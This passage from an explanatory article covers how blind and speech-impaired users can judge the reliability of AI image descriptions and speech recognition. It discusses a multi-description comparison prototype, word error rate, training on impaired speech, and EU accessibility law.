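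### Comparing nine descriptions at once

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes a prototype that automates the habit of trying several apps. The prototype sends a photograph to three models, three times each. Another model breaks the nine descriptions into separate claims, groups those about the same thing, and summarises where the descriptions agree and disagree. The user might hear that a coffee table's top is marble in five descriptions, glass in three and wood in one.

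Fifteen blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images, with up to four minutes for each.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or unverifiable claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

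Participants who had the combined version flagged nearly five times as many claims as those with one description, and most of the flags were justified. The comparison makes the new design look better than it is, though, because nine descriptions contain more false claims to find than one. Chen and colleagues also chose images likely to make the models disagree. With a clear photograph of a soup can, the extra reading might only waste users' time or make them doubt a correct answer.

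The bigger weakness is that models can make the same mistake. When participants had the combined version, inconsistency was the reason for 94% of the claims they flagged, so they would probably have missed an error that all nine descriptions shared. In Garg and colleagues' test, all four models failed to identify a blurred, rotated box of Mucinex, a cough medicine. If they had all named the same wrong medicine, comparing them would have made the error more convincing. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) recommends checking descriptions of scientific figures by comparing models and asking colleagues what they think.

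Another approach is to let users check a chatbot's answers by touch. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), Liu, Dua and colleagues turned a laptop's trackpad into a map. A hum grows louder as the user's finger nears a building. When the finger reaches it, the trackpad vibrates and the computer says the building's name. The user can ask the chatbot where the theatre is and then feel whether it is there. The chatbot's answers matched the map on 83.0% of 393 test questions, and on at least 95% of those about direction and distance from the finger.

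Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried the map and used it to check spoken directions. The chatbot and the map rely on the same data, so this check can expose the chatbot's mistakes but not the map's. Touch may also make people more careful in general. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites earlier work in which exploring an image by touch made blind people more sceptical of AI errors than hearing a caption did.

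A person crossing a road has no time for any of these checks. *VIABench* (2026), by Liu, Yang and colleagues, tests models on videos filmed mostly by visually impaired people, and finds that the models struggle most with warning about hazards in time. A model has to speak before the user reaches the kerb and stay quiet when there is nothing important to report. Penda's clinics faced the same problem of setting an alert threshold, but here the model has only a few seconds to decide.

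### Word error rate

With speech recognition, the trouble starts before there is any answer to check. Testers usually measure it by comparing the product's transcript with what the person said. They count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I), and divide by the number of words the person spoke (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a man with slurred speech says "turn off the heater in my bedroom", and the transcript reads "turn on the heater in bedroom now". The product replaced "off" with "on", left out "my" and added "now", which makes three errors in seven words, or 43%.

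Only the first of those errors would leave the heater running. Without the others, the word error rate would fall to 14%, but the product would still do the opposite of what he asked. A transcript whose only error was "a" in place of "the" would also score 14% but do no harm. Some tests therefore add a semantic score, which measures how much of the meaning the transcript keeps.

Speech recognition used to work poorly for people with impaired speech, even when they said very simple things. *Feasibility of Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017) cites a word error rate of 13% for single digits spoken by deaf people whose speech was hard to understand, compared with almost no errors for hearing people. Developers had generally trained the software on hearing people's voices.

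### Training on impaired speech

Google's Project Euphonia set out to train better speech recognition models on recordings from people with impaired speech. One method is to adapt a model to a single person. The user records a set of phrases, and the developer trains a copy of the general model on them so that it learns the user's pronunciation. Jordan Green and colleagues reported in 2021 on 432 people who had each recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median word error rate was 4.6% with personal models and 31% with models trained on typical speech.

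That is enough to turn a product people would give up on into one they can use. But the test used short phrases, which are easier to recognise than conversation, and making 300 recordings is a lot to ask of somebody who finds speaking tiring.

The other method is to train one model on many people with impaired speech, so that it works better for a new user from the start. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects recordings for this. Its 2025 competition used over 400 hours of speech from more than 500 people. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best team reached a word error rate of 8.11% and a semantic score of 88.44%.

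*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports that in a second competition, the organisers' own system had a word error rate of 21.53% on the first hidden test set, and an earlier entry reduced that to 11.95%. The character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of words, fell from 15.26% to 8.30%. The two competitions had different tests, so their error rates don't necessarily show that recognition has got worse since 2025.

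An error rate of 8% is still high for giving commands. If each word had an 8.11% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only about 55% of seven-word commands would be transcribed without errors. In practice, errors cluster in the speech of certain people, which an average doesn't show. If nine speakers had an error rate of 3% and a tenth had 54%, the average would be 8.1%, but the product would barely work for the tenth speaker.

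Progress also depends on the language. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in LowResource Languages* (2025) describes a project in Akan, a language spoken in Ghana. Training on impaired speech cut the word error rate by 21.7%, compared with 31% and 39% in earlier work on English. These are relative cuts, so 21.7% would reduce 40 errors in 100 words to about 31. The English models had a better starting point and almost a million recordings, mostly of short, scripted phrases, while the Akan speakers talked freely for up to 59 seconds.

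Unlike a blind person checking the description of a photograph, people with impaired speech know what the transcript should say. A product that displays it before acting gives them a good chance of catching a mistake. Correcting the mistake by voice could fail for the same reason as the first attempt, so they also need to be able to type or choose from a list. The product would also have to work with a switch or an eye tracker for people who have difficulty with both speech and hand movements.

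### Accessibility rules

The best-known technical rules are the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). They set criteria that a tester can check, at three levels called A, AA and AAA. For example, images need a text alternative, people must be able to operate the page with a keyboard, and text must stand out from its background. Software can find an image with no description, but a person has to judge whether a description is accurate. A quick screen reader test would have caught the fault in Apple's email summaries, which VoiceOver read as "Loading".

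Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required certain products and services, including smartphones, online shops and consumer banking, to be accessible. Among other things, covered products that use speech must offer an alternative to speaking, which helps people whose speech is still not recognised reliably.

Article 16(l) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to meet the accessibility requirements of the European Accessibility Act and of an older law on public-sector websites and apps. This requirement is postponed along with the duty of human oversight. It matters more for products like hiring tools than for apps that describe photographs, which aren't high-risk just because their users are blind. A blind recruiter would need to be able to find the stop button and override a score with a screen reader. If the tool explained its scores only with a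 coloured chart, the recruiter wouldn't have the information needed to decide when to intervene.

### A screen reader can read it, but is it true?

Chen and colleagues' prototype shows that a product can pass a technical check and still leave people unable to judge whether its output is reliable. The researchers followed W3C's guidelines and tested the interface with three major screen readers. Participants given a single description could hear every word, but they flagged only about one claim for every two images. They rated the descriptions 5.78 out of 7 for reliability, even though the images were chosen to cause errors. Before the experiment, they had rated AI descriptions in general 4.56.

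Better labels or headings wouldn't have helped, because the interface gave participants nothing to compare the description with. Adding a source doesn't necessarily solve this either. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), a paper on making scientific documents accessible, describes a system whose answers cite the underlying records. It notes that providing these references doesn't establish whether a blind reader can practically check an answer by opening a data file or going back to the original PDF.

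Only tests with disabled people can establish whether they can tell when an AI product is wrong. MacLeod and colleagues noted that developers had usually asked sighted people to rate captions while looking at the picture, which makes a wrong caption easy to spot. In a better test, blind people would photograph their own groceries and hear descriptions that are sometimes wrong. The team would count how many wrong descriptions participants accepted and how many right ones they rejected, and time each check. A sighted person would need to confirm what each item is before anyone eats it.

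A team testing speech recognition should recruit people with mild and severe speech impairments and publish the error rate for each speaker as well as the average. It should also count how often a spoken command has the intended result, such as turning off a heater.
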